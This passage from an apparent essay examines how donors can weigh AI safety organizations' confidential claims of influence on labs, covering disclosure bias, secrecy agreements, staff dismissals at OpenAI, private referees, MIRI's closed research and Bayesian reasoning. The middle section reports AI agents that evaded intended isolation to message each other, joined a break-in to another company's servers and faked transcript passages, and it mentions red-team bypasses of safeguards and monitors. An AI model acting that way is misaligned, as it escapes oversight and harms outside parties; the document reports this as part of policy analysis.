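The improvement also didn't last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the newer Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the indefensible topics at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high one. The comparable figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 35%. Across a year of Gemini Pro models, the paper found that the rate varied widely between releases, with no overall trend. This weakens the case for FAR.AI's influence, because a large fall after a warning is poorer evidence of it when the rate often changes a lot anyway.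 FAR.AI had also issued its warning after a particularly bad version, so the next one was likely to look better whether or not Google acted on it.

Founders Pledge published its account several months after this update and did not mention that the problem had returned. The grant may still be a good one. It pays for tests that FAR.AI is developing for the European Union's AI Office, and the company's lapse is a fair argument for giving a regulator the means to check. But donors who read only about the 50-point fall would have thought that FAR.AI had solved the problem.

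FAR.AI could report the relapse without Google's permission because it tested models that any customer could use. If it had depended on private access and Google's approval, donors might have heard about the success in 2025 but not the failure in 2026.

### Which cases become public

These three cases are not a reliable guide to the work that is still hidden. They are too few to give an average, and they are unrepresentative because the reasons a case becomes public are connected to how it turned out.

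Labs' control over publication is one source of bias. Suppose, for illustration, that safety organizations carry out 20 private reviews, and that labs follow most of the advice in eight and ignore it in 12. The labs then approve public accounts of six of the successes and two of the failures. Donors see eight cases, of which six (75%) were successes, although the true rate was 40%. Selective approval therefore makes donors overestimate how often labs take advice. The gpt-oss review may well be such a favorable case, since OpenAI later used it to demonstrate the value of outside review.

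Lab approval can also make donors underestimate how serious the hidden findings are. A lab has more to lose by announcing that an outsider caught a dangerous fault just before release than by announcing that reviewers improved one of its tests. Some of the largest successes may therefore be missing from the public record. FAR.AI's work on GPT-5 is a partial exception. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI bypassed all of the model's real-time safeguards and that OpenAI mitigated the vulnerability before release, but leaves further details for later.

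Safety organizations also choose what to disclose, and they have a reason to tell donors about the advice that labs followed. This inflates estimates of their influence even when no lab has a say in the text. FAR.AI's report on Gemini 3 Pro is a welcome exception, but donors can't count on every organization to check whether its successes lasted.

Leaks and complaints create the opposite bias. People rarely expose an arrangement they think is harmless, and Epoch's contractor spoke up because OpenAI's role seemed troubling. A donor who judges every confidential relationship by the ones that cause a scandal will think safety organizations are less independent than they are.

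The absence of a scandal doesn't show that an organization has nothing to hide. FrontierMath involved more than 60 mathematicians, any of whom might have objected once they learned who was paying. If a lab quietly paid a group of five people who all knew and approved, the payment might never come out.

The upward and downward biases don't cancel, because they mostly affect different judgments. Approved accounts and success stories inflate a donor's estimate of how much an organization achieves, while leaks make the donor trust it too little. A donor should expect labs to follow hidden advice less often than in the public cases, though a few hidden successes may be larger than any public one. They should also expect most hidden relationships to be less troubling than Epoch's. Outsiders can't tell how large these corrections should be, because they can't count the cases that remain secret.

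## Why do labs and safety organizations agree to secrecy?

Labs want secrecy to protect their trade secrets, security and reputations, and safety organizations accept it because they would otherwise learn much less. These are good reasons to hide many technical details, but few of them justify hiding the fact that a lab took advice.

An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 helps test these arguments. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. To investigate, OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and a researcher contracted to METR from Redwood Research, another safety organization. On August 26, they reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to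 isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

### Reasons to hide technical details

A lab spends heavily on methods that a competitor could copy cheaply. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the Hugging Face report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some in the public version and marked each paraphrase. Safety organizations have their own reason to protect this material. Many worry that competition makes labs careless, and a leaked training method could help every other lab move faster.

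Security is a related concern, because each outside organization with access gives thieves another target. According to METR's *Updates* page, in 2026 attackers stole a METR key for using public models, and later somebody systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. Still, a lab could reasonably ask METR not to announce its current access to an unreleased model, since attackers would then know where to look. That would justify hiding the relationship itself, but only until the test is over.

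Some findings are dangerous to publish. Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. METR published its account on October 22, ten weeks after the test ended. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had told METR it had patched the weaknesses affecting its live systems, though METR had not checked this. The time needed for repairs is a good reason to delay publication but a poor reason never to publish, and it doesn't require hiding who ran the test.

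### Reasons to hide the advice itself

People speak more frankly in private. An engineer might call a monitor "robust" in print but admit in a closed meeting that nobody has tried it on the newest model. Safety organizations can also raise a suspicion in private before they are sure of it.

Private reports clearly helped the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. After the investigators questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data in their first private report, the company invited them back for two more days. After they noted in the second report that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. On that third visit, the investigators also corrected their belief that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work. If they had published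 their first report immediately, OpenAI might have spent August defending itself instead of collecting more data for them.

Protecting candor is a reason to keep drafts private and to conceal who said what. It rarely requires hiding that the conversations happened, and Wijk and colleagues published the dates of all three visits. It may require this if only one or two people at a lab could have considered the advice, because naming the organization might identify them.

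The best argument for hiding the advice altogether is that labs may be more willing to take it. A lab that credits an outsider with finding a dangerous fault admits that its own staff missed it and invites questions from journalists, regulators and customers. Tern, the invented nonprofit from earlier, might persuade the lab to delay a release by three weeks only if the lab can describe the delay as routine. Tern's staff care more about the monitor than the credit, so they should probably accept that deal. If this goes smoothly for the lab, it may also ask Tern for help again.

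This argument relies mostly on a plausible guess about how companies behave, but evaluators seem to believe it. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew they might discourage labs from inviting outside researchers to investigate serious incidents. This concern affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, much as METR's need for good working relationships had affected its earlier risk report.

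OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face incident is some evidence to the contrary. In its technical report, OpenAI named METR and Redwood and wrote that their assessment had informed its analysis, even though the incident was about as embarrassing as any in the company's history. But the attack was already public, so OpenAI probably had more to gain than to lose by naming independent investigators. That reasoning doesn't apply to a lab that fixes a fault the public hasn't heard about.

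Finally, labs can refuse access. On July 28, METR proposed that labs log incidents of AI misbehavior and open the most serious to deeper investigation. No known contract or law forced OpenAI to agree, and METR's team arrived the following evening. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and analyzed them using roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. They could not have done this work without access. A safety organization that rejects a lab's terms may learn nothing, and the lab may turn to a less demanding one.

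The argument that organizations must accept secrecy to get access could justify any restriction a lab demands, whether or not disclosure would hurt anyone. It holds only if the lab would otherwise refuse access, and organizations can find that out only by asking for better terms. Sometimes they get them, as when OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of the Hugging Face investigation.

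### What secrecy costs

Secrecy gives a lab opportunities to soften findings. OpenAI's comments on the Hugging Face report went beyond redactions, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR had reported no change of tone after OpenAI reviewed its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The investigators stand by their conclusions, and some of the edits were presumably improvements. But readers can't compare the drafts, so they can't tell whether a given edit made the report more accurate or just gentler.

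Complaints from OpenAI's former staff suggest that the pressure is real. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on attempts to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Windows Central, summarizing a WIRED report, described at least two later departures by researchers who thought OpenAI was too guarded about unfavorable research. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, dismissed those claims in an internal memo. A lab has more power over employees than over an independent nonprofit, so these complaints are only indirect evidence about outside evaluators. They are relevant mainly because OpenAI's communications staff also reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.

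Defenders of secrecy can reply that a softened report is better than none, and that the lab still gets the blunt version. This is a strong reply if the goal is to reduce risk, since the lab's engineers have to fix the fault. But donors, regulators and other labs with the same weakness don't get the blunt version.

Confidentiality also makes errors harder to catch. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that the agents had successfully faked, although only on a small scale. An outside expert might spot a misreading that the investigators missed, but only with the transcripts, which OpenAI holds. Private checking did correct the misunderstanding about PHASEONE, because OpenAI had extra data, but no outside reader could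 have corrected it. A lab could reduce this problem without publishing anything by giving the same data to a second team under an NDA.

The public may also take METR's silence about a lab it works with as approval. Even a published report can cause this confusion. OpenAI chose which dates the Hugging Face investigation would cover, and the agreed scope left out a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. The investigators also couldn't check OpenAI's report before it came out. Someone who heard only that METR had investigated might think it had endorsed OpenAI's repairs, which it hadn't examined.

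Wijk and colleagues stated these limits plainly, which is the obvious remedy and does a lab very little harm. A safety organization can hide a monitor's design while admitting that it never tested the monitor. If the lab also hides the relationship, the public sees no approval that it could misread, but it also can't correct the lab's account of what happened.

On balance, the case for secrecy is convincing for technical details and private drafts. It is weaker for hiding that an organization advised a lab at all, because most of the reasons expire or apply only to particular facts. The main exception is fear of embarrassment, which can justify hiding the advice when the lab would otherwise reject it. But donors can't know how often that is true, and labs have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

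### The dismissals at OpenAI

Five weeks after the Hugging Face report, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the attack. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe.

The events that led OpenAI to fire three safety researchers seem to have begun with a leak. On September 1, the technology news outlet The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to see. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI tried to find the source. OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers that month and asked them to unlock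 their personal phones. The company fired them on October 1.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on October 8. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied being the source for The Information and said they had followed the working norms of the time. They gave different accounts of OpenAI's reasons for firing them. In Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason aloud, never in writing, and that it was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. By Balesni's account in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment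 to safety* (2026), OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI replied publicly on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and called the matter a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that it had dismissed the researchers over safety concerns or for speaking out. The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not said publicly what information they mishandled. METR declined to comment.

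On October 22, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to EconoTimes, that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI regarded the app as unapproved but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt was the Redwood researcher on the Hugging Face investigation, so OpenAI had chosen to show him some confidential material. The company reportedly suspected that he had also heard about the design of Astra, which his role in the investigation wouldn't have entitled him to.

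Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and he could still have used a forbidden channel or shared too much. OpenAI could have been enforcing a real rule, but more harshly because it disliked how close its staff were to outsiders. If the messages have disappeared, neither side may ever be able to prove what they contained.

The episode shows that permission to deal with an outside evaluator doesn't fully protect a lab employee. The boundary between helpful openness and misconduct can be unclear, and the lab decides afterward where it was. In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, which he described as sharing a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. But the public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI punishes employees merely for cooperating with evaluators. Wang's stated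 offense had nothing to do with METR, and a few disputed cases aren't enough to estimate the risk for a typical employee.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow evaluators' access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which it included in its embedded assessments in November. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI used the dismissals to narrow access. At least one researcher considers the new access much narrower than OpenAI had promised, but nothing links that to the dismissals.

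Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. They have an obvious interest in saying so, although people inside OpenAI were also well placed to notice. It is reasonable to infer that staff will now be less willing to confirm an outside group's influence on a lab, though neither statement was about that. An engineer who told Tern's donors about the delayed release was already taking a risk, and has now seen Korbak lose a job in a dispute about talking to METR. The engineer has more reason to worry, because talking to METR was at least part of Korbak's job, while talking to donors is not part of an engineer's.

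If this is right, a lab employee's refusal to vouch for a safety organization became weaker evidence against the organization after October 2026. Official acknowledgments, such as OpenAI's credit to METR and Redwood, should be less affected because the company approves them. But the lab would then have more control over whose help donors hear about.

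## How do funders and charity reviewers handle private claims now?

Funders and charity reviewers mostly rely on someone they trust to look at the private evidence and report back. The clearest public example concerns the Effective Institutions Project (EIP), a nonprofit that tries to influence how governments and large technology companies deal with AI. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that EIP had scored "some big wins", including helping to improve safety practices at a major AI lab. He said he had confirmed this from private information, but gave no details because he had been asked to keep them confidential.

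Mowshowitz writes about AI full time and has served three times as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which makes grants on its recommenders' advice. He acts as a referee for EIP's secret success. A referee is someone who has seen private evidence for a confidential claim and vouches for it to others. He put EIP in his highest confidence category and wished he had allocated it more of SFF's money.

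### What the public can see of EIP's work

For the work that EIP can discuss, Mowshowitz refers readers to *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, a write-up by Founders Pledge, which both recommends and funds charities. The write-up, which seems to date from 2024, mostly describes aims and methods. EIP introduces people at the labs to safety researchers, commissions reports on how bodies such as the US National Security Council could respond to AI risks, and teaches donors about the field. The most concrete examples are a workshop EIP helped run for funders who planned to give away hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024, and a six-session course it was preparing for donors interested in AI. Founders Pledge thinks EIP could affect the decisions of major AI companies, but it doesn't name a lab that EIP has influenced.

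Even together, the two accounts leave gaps at all four links between a donation and a lower risk of disaster.

| Link | Mowshowitz | Founders Pledge | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | No description of the work with the lab | Workshops, introductions, reports and advice to donors | What EIP did for this lab, and when |
| Influence on a decision | EIP helped improve the lab's safety practices | An aim, without an example | Which lab, which practices, and who else helped |
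| Counterfactual difference | Nothing specific to the lab | Nothing specific to a lab | Whether the lab would have made the change anyway |
| Reduced risk | Counts the change as a big win | Nothing specific to a lab | How much the change mattered, and whether it lasted |

Readers also don't know how Mowshowitz confirmed the claim. He may have talked to the person at the lab who made the decision, or read EIP's own account and found it convincing. He doesn't say whether the lab or EIP wanted the details kept secret.

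Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists a grant for four small EIP pilot projects on attitudes to AI safety in big technology companies. One was a pilot study for helping Google understand the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, so Google could be the lab that Mowshowitz had in mind. But neither Founders Pledge nor Mowshowitz connects the grant to the secret success, and another of the pilots looked into starting a think tank aimed at AI labs in general.

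EIP also advises several major donors on where to give, so a reputation based partly on a secret success can affect grants to other organizations.

### Other private endorsements

Mowshowitz's post contains several more endorsements that rely on private evidence, and the evidence varies a lot.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does research and advocacy. Its public record includes a well-known statement on AI risk and work in support of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Mowshowitz adds that CAIS has also improved things in ways that are not public, and that he knows about some of these and not others. He concludes that the policy world would be a lot worse without it. His admission is helpful because it shows that he can't vouch for some of these achievements himself and is presumably repeating what CAIS or somebody else told him. He may have based his conclusion on the public record and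 the achievements he does know about, but readers can't tell.

He says even less about the Foundation for American Innovation, a pro-technology think tank with good access to Republicans. He has "private reasons to believe" it has been effective, but doesn't say at what. He says he has often disagreed strongly with two of its best-known AI specialists, so he isn't simply praising people who share his views.

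Mowshowitz was more open about how he checked the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. He named three people who had endorsed its influence, including a former special adviser to the prime minister. He then asked a trusted source with experience in the British government, who was a fan and pointed to some good things the think tank had helped with. From this private reference he could judge the think tank's past work, but not whether it should get more money. He still gave it his lowest confidence rating, because he worried that it was asking the government for too little, that it was a large organization, and that Britain might not have much influence elsewhere.

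Mowshowitz included AI Safety Cape Town, a small South African group, on the list because one person whose opinion he values had strongly endorsed it in private. He explained this and gave the group a low confidence rating.

### How much checking a referee can do

Mowshowitz warns his readers not to rely on him too heavily. He spent well over the required hours on SFF's 2024 and 2025 rounds, but he still could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to use rules of thumb. He tells readers to assume that any organization he didn't already know got less attention than it should get before a large donation. He advises anyone giving an amount they consider substantial to do a proportionate amount of research.

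Donors can't follow this sensible advice for the secret part of EIP's record. They can study EIP's reports, ask about its budget and talk to people who have attended its workshops, but they can't repeat the most important check unless EIP shows them what it showed Mowshowitz.

The list also omits most of Mowshowitz's negative judgments. If he thinks an organization is a poor choice for further donations, or expects his full opinion to do it more harm than good, he leaves it "silently not listed", so readers would probably never learn about a private check that went badly. They also can't treat an absence as a warning, because some organizations asked to be left out and he didn't have time to look at others.

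Endorsements also go out of date. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) said he had not had time to renew the list that season and offered a shorter set of suggestions instead. For many of the listed organizations, readers therefore still have only the 2025 entries, some of them based on 2024 investigations.

Professional funders have more time than Mowshowitz did, but there are very few of them. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide do this job and together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 45 people direct $300 million, each is responsible for an average of nearly $7 million a year. Hazell expects the total to pass $1 billion a year soon. Grantmakers also have to look for founders and come up with new projects, which leaves less time for finding someone at a lab who can confirm a claim.

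Funders can save time by judging the organization instead of each claim. Mowshowitz advises donors not to make charities prove their cost-effectiveness again every year, and to presume that people who have earned their trust have good reasons for their next project. Teles and Schmitt give similar advice about political advocates, and secrecy weakens both approaches in the same way.

### A success credited to the wrong organization

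Secure AI Project campaigns for laws that would make large AI developers publish their safety and security protocols. Longterm Wiki's *Secure AI Project*, an entry in a machine-written reference work, reports that Mowshowitz credited the organization with "big wins", including better safety practices at a major AI lab. In his post, Mowshowitz credited EIP with that success. He praised Secure AI Project warmly, having worked with it himself, but didn't credit it with a secret success at a lab.

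The entry mixes up other details from the same post. It praises Secure AI Project for scenario planning, which Mowshowitz had admired at a different organization, and it gives large donors the contact address of a legal charity. It also says the details of the lab's changes are confidential to protect ongoing relationships, a reason Mowshowitz never gave.

Anyone can catch this mistake by opening Mowshowitz's post. But the claim was easy to attribute to the wrong organization because it names no lab, date or practice. If he had been able to write that EIP persuaded a particular lab to change a particular test, a reader might have wondered why a group that lobbies for legislation was doing that.

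### MIRI's private research

Charity reviewers faced an earlier form of this problem in 2018, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the mathematical foundations of safe AI, decided to keep its own research secret. MIRI's *2018 Update*, by its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most new results would stay inside the organization unless it explicitly decided to release them, which it would usually do only if it expected a specific benefit for safety.

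MIRI was not under an NDA with a lab. It chose this policy, and Soares gave several reasons:

- **Risk.** A theory of how to make AI controllable might also help people build more powerful AI, and it is hard to predict in advance which ideas would do so.
- **Freedom to think.** Researchers had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. They reported that they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they knew that nobody would share what they said.
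- **Time.** Explaining half-formed ideas takes effort, and Soares thought that few outsiders would get much from them.

Soares accepted that the policy would make it harder to work with researchers elsewhere, which he considered a real drawback. He also said he was explaining his view of the decision, not making an argument that should persuade everyone.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the step was useful if only because others could learn from its consequences. Four days after the announcement, MIRI opened its annual fundraiser. MIRI (2018) reported that it raised $946,981 from 345 donors, above its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million. Hundreds of people were evidently willing to pay for research they might never read, although many may have been going by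 what MIRI had already published. The total doesn't show how many earlier donors stopped giving.

One of those who stopped was Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer who compared the output of AI safety organizations with their budgets every year. In December 2018, Larks described the new policy as very awkward for donors, because charlatans can take advantage of them if they fund anyone who claims to do important secret work, but refusing to fund such work encourages researchers to publish dangerous ideas for money. Larks pointed out that an organization might also publish nothing because it had failed to produce anything, because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something bad.

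Larks considered some ways donors could handle secret research. They could rely on the researchers' moral character, but this would require people of almost perfect integrity, and Larks didn't think MIRI or many other organizations qualified. They could hope that employees would leak evidence of wrongdoing without leaking dangerous ideas. Or large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to small donors, though Larks didn't know of MIRI arranging this. Seven years later, Mowshowitz did roughly this for EIP, but as a grant recommender rather than a large donor.

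Larks had given to MIRI for many years and considered its past work groundbreaking, but did not donate to it that year, mainly because of the lack of disclosure. Larks also noted that MIRI already had a large budget and reserves. Larks gave instead to organizations whose published work Larks could read, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Larks printed the decision in a simple letter-substitution code so that readers could make up their own minds first.

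If MIRI was right that its ideas were dangerous, Larks's decision penalized it for being responsible. But MIRI had set the policy itself, so it could have released some results in response. An organization under an NDA with a lab may not be able to win back a donor like Larks.

### How MIRI's defenders replied

*On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) opened a discussion of the policy on LessWrong. Ben Pace called the policy "quite sensible" for an organization that cared only about research progress, but a very bad strategy for outreach and building the field. Another commenter, who was planning a dissertation on a related subject, said it would be frustrating to spend time rediscovering things MIRI already knew.

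Larks raised the same objection in the following year's review. A supporter of MIRI replied that secrecy had changed less than it seemed to, because hardly anyone had checked MIRI's work when it was public. Most academics had ignored it, and the few researchers who engaged with it tended to say they didn't see why it would succeed. The supporter had always recommended donating to MIRI because of how its leaders reasoned about AI, which donors could still judge from the leaders' public essays.

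The supporter also argued against the suspicion that MIRI was hiding a lack of results. In 2016 MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. It had spent almost six months deciding whether to release the method, so it had been slow to publish even when it had a good result. MIRI had also admitted that its progress in 2019 was slower than expected, which the supporter thought made it less likely that MIRI was trying to impress people.

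Another commenter said that Open Philanthropy, a major funder now called Coefficient Giving, had evaluated MIRI's research and made a substantial donation because it liked the logical induction paper. The supporter agreed, and recalled that Open Philanthropy had previously thought MIRI's work was pretty terrible. If both remembered correctly, a single published result changed the mind of one of the field's largest donors. The supporter said MIRI should write up at least a few clear results over the next few years, and worried that secrecy was harming public discussion of AI risk.

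*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* described MIRI's shift to policy and public outreach. By late 2025, according to Mowshowitz, MIRI was mainly campaigning for an international agreement to halt AI progress. He attributes the change to MIRI's belief that research on controlling AI was very unlikely to advance fast enough. This doesn't settle the argument with Larks, because MIRI's research could have been good but too slow. People who donated in 2018 learned that MIRI had lost confidence in its old strategy, but not whether the private work had been any good.

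### Grants that public lists leave out

Funders also keep some information confidential. Founders Pledge warns that its database of grantees is incomplete, partly because of confidentiality, and doesn't give the number or value of the missing grants. Manifund's *Trace* database covers AI safety grants from many funders, but it is based on public sources, so unannounced grants would be missing from it too.

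Funders can have good reasons to hide a grant, such as a donor who wants privacy or a grantee working somewhere that foreign money would cause trouble. But hidden grants make confidential work even harder to judge. Suppose a foundation quietly gives Tern, the invented nonprofit from earlier, $600,000 to test a lab's agents. Tern then asks other donors for $400,000 toward "confidential work with leading developers". A donor who searches *Trace* finds no grant for this work and concludes that the work depends on their money, though Tern might have run the same tests without it. If Tern later reports a success, the donor will think it cost $400,000 when it cost $1 million.

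Reviewers can have undisclosed funders too. Mowshowitz says that anonymous donors allow him to write full time and never try to influence his decisions. He is unusually careful to disclose his other ties, noting for example that he sits on the board of one organization on his list and that another helps handle his own funding. Nothing suggests that his donors had anything to do with his endorsement of EIP, but readers can't check whether any of them also fund EIP or work at the lab it influenced. This would hardly matter for a public claim, because readers could look at the evidence themselves.

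## What can a donor infer from a claim that nobody can check?

A donor who can't check a confidential claim can still ask how likely the organization would be to make it if it were false. The claim is strong evidence of influence if organizations without influence would rarely make it, but almost no evidence if nearly all of them would.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this into a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), an article about weighing evidence in court, gives a version that is easy to use by hand:

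posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

### A worked example

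The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 20 out of 100 safety organizations have influenced a frontier lab, meaning that the lab changed a decision because of their work. Tern, the invented nonprofit that found a way past a lab's monitor, is one of the 100. A donor who knows nothing else about Tern should start with a 20% probability that it has influenced a lab.

Tern then makes a confidential claim. Influential organizations do this 60% of the time, and otherwise keep quiet out of modesty or because an NDA forbids even a hint. Organizations without influence do it 30% of the time, and some of them sincerely but wrongly believe that a lab took their advice. The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2, which raises the chance that Tern is influential from 20% to 33%. Out of 100 organizations, 12 of the 20 influential ones make the claim and so do 24 of the other 80, so 12 of the 36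 claims are true.

Now a referee vouches for Tern. A referee with independent evidence, such as a conversation with the engineer who rebuilt the monitor, might vouch for 50% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a ratio of 5. A referee who has heard only Tern's account is much worse at filtering out false claims, and might vouch for 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, a ratio of 1.5.

| What the donor knows | Latest likelihood ratio | Odds of real influence | Chance |
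|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific to Tern | None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Tern makes a confidential claim | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Tern makes the claim, and an independent referee vouches for it | 5 | 5 to 2 | 71% |
| Tern makes the claim, and a referee who heard only Tern's account vouches for it | 1.5 | 3 to 4 | 43% |

The difference between 71% and 43% comes entirely from how the referee learned about the claim. Mowshowitz's readers don't know how he confirmed EIP's success, so they can't tell which ratio better fits his endorsement.

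If 60% of influential organizations make confidential claims, it doesn't follow that 60% of confidential claims are true. That share also depends on how few organizations had real influence in the first place. Donors who forget this make a mistake closely related to what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, blood from a crime scene matches a defendant's, and an expert says that an unrelated person would match 5% of the time. This doesn't make the defendant 95% likely to be the source. If the chance was only 1% before the test, the match raises it to about 17%.

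The least certain number in Tern's case is the 30%, because nobody has measured how often organizations without influence make confidential claims. Tern's claim alone would raise the chance that it has influence to 75% if only 5% of those organizations made such claims, but to just 21% if 55% did. Two donors who agree about an organization may therefore still disagree about its confidential claim, because they have different estimates of how common exaggeration is.

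### When two referees have the same source

Suppose a second referee also vouches for Tern. If the two referees saw separate evidence of equal quality, the donor can multiply the odds by 5 again and reach 93%. But if both talked to the same engineer, the donor should expect the second to vouch once the first has, whether or not the engineer was right. If the second would agree 95% of the time when the claim is true and 90% of the time when it is false, the ratio is about 1.06, which raises the chance from 71.4% to 72.5%. The small gain comes from the possibility that the second referee would have noticed something the first missed.

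The mistake is worse with weak referees. If five people have each heard Tern's director tell the story of the monitor over dinner, and all five recommend Tern, a donor who multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each of them would reach 79%, higher than with one referee who had checked. The right answer is still not far above 43%, because all five recommendations rest on the same story.

Jury theorists have studied this problem. In the classic model, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided the jurors are competent and judge independently. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, pointed out that real jurors arguably never judge independently, because they all see the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, enlarging the jury does not protect against it.

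Courts have made this mistake too. At the British trial of Sally Clark, accused of murdering two infant sons, a pediatrician put the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like Clark's at 1 in 8,543. The pediatrician then squared that figure and told the court that the chance of two was 1 in 73 million. Squaring assumes the deaths were independent, but they probably weren't, because genes or surroundings may put a whole family at risk. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction.

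Most people seem at least somewhat prone to double-counting information that reaches them by several routes. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many participants made this error, although people varied a lot. Donors have it harder than those participants in one respect, since a referee who promised secrecy may be unable to say where the information came from.

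### The penalty for saying nothing

In the invented example, 40% of the influential organizations and 70% of the others stay silent instead of making a confidential claim. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore 40/70, or about 0.57, which lowers the chance that an organization is influential from 20% to 12.5%. Of the 100 organizations, 64 are silent, and eight of those are influential.

Suppose Tern is one of the eight because its NDA forbids any mention of the work. Tern changed a lab's decision and honored the agreement, and a donor who reasons perfectly now thinks less of it than before. If an organization had exaggerated, the same donor would have raised their estimate of it to 33%.

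The donor can't fix this by giving silent organizations the benefit of the doubt. The average chance across all 100 organizations has to stay at 20%, so if making a claim raises an organization's chance, staying silent must lower it. A donor who refuses to mark Tern down for silence has to stop giving other organizations credit for their claims.

Knowing the reason for the silence solves this problem. If the donor knows that Tern's contract forbids any claim, the silence is no evidence either way, because Tern would have been silent with or without influence. The ratio is then 1, and the chance of influence stays at 20%. The chance might even rise, because an NDA with a lab shows that the lab was willing to share something with Tern, and organizations with access presumably influence labs more often than those without. But the contract may itself be secret, as it would be under the terms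 in the excerpts that OpenAI published.

### Why silence is usually bad news

The example assumed how often each kind of organization keeps quiet. Economists have studied why anyone with good news would keep quiet, and in the simplest case nobody with good news does.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that holds anywhere from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, because the buyer will count the apples later, but can be vague or say nothing. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same logic, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague and may as well disclose the true number.

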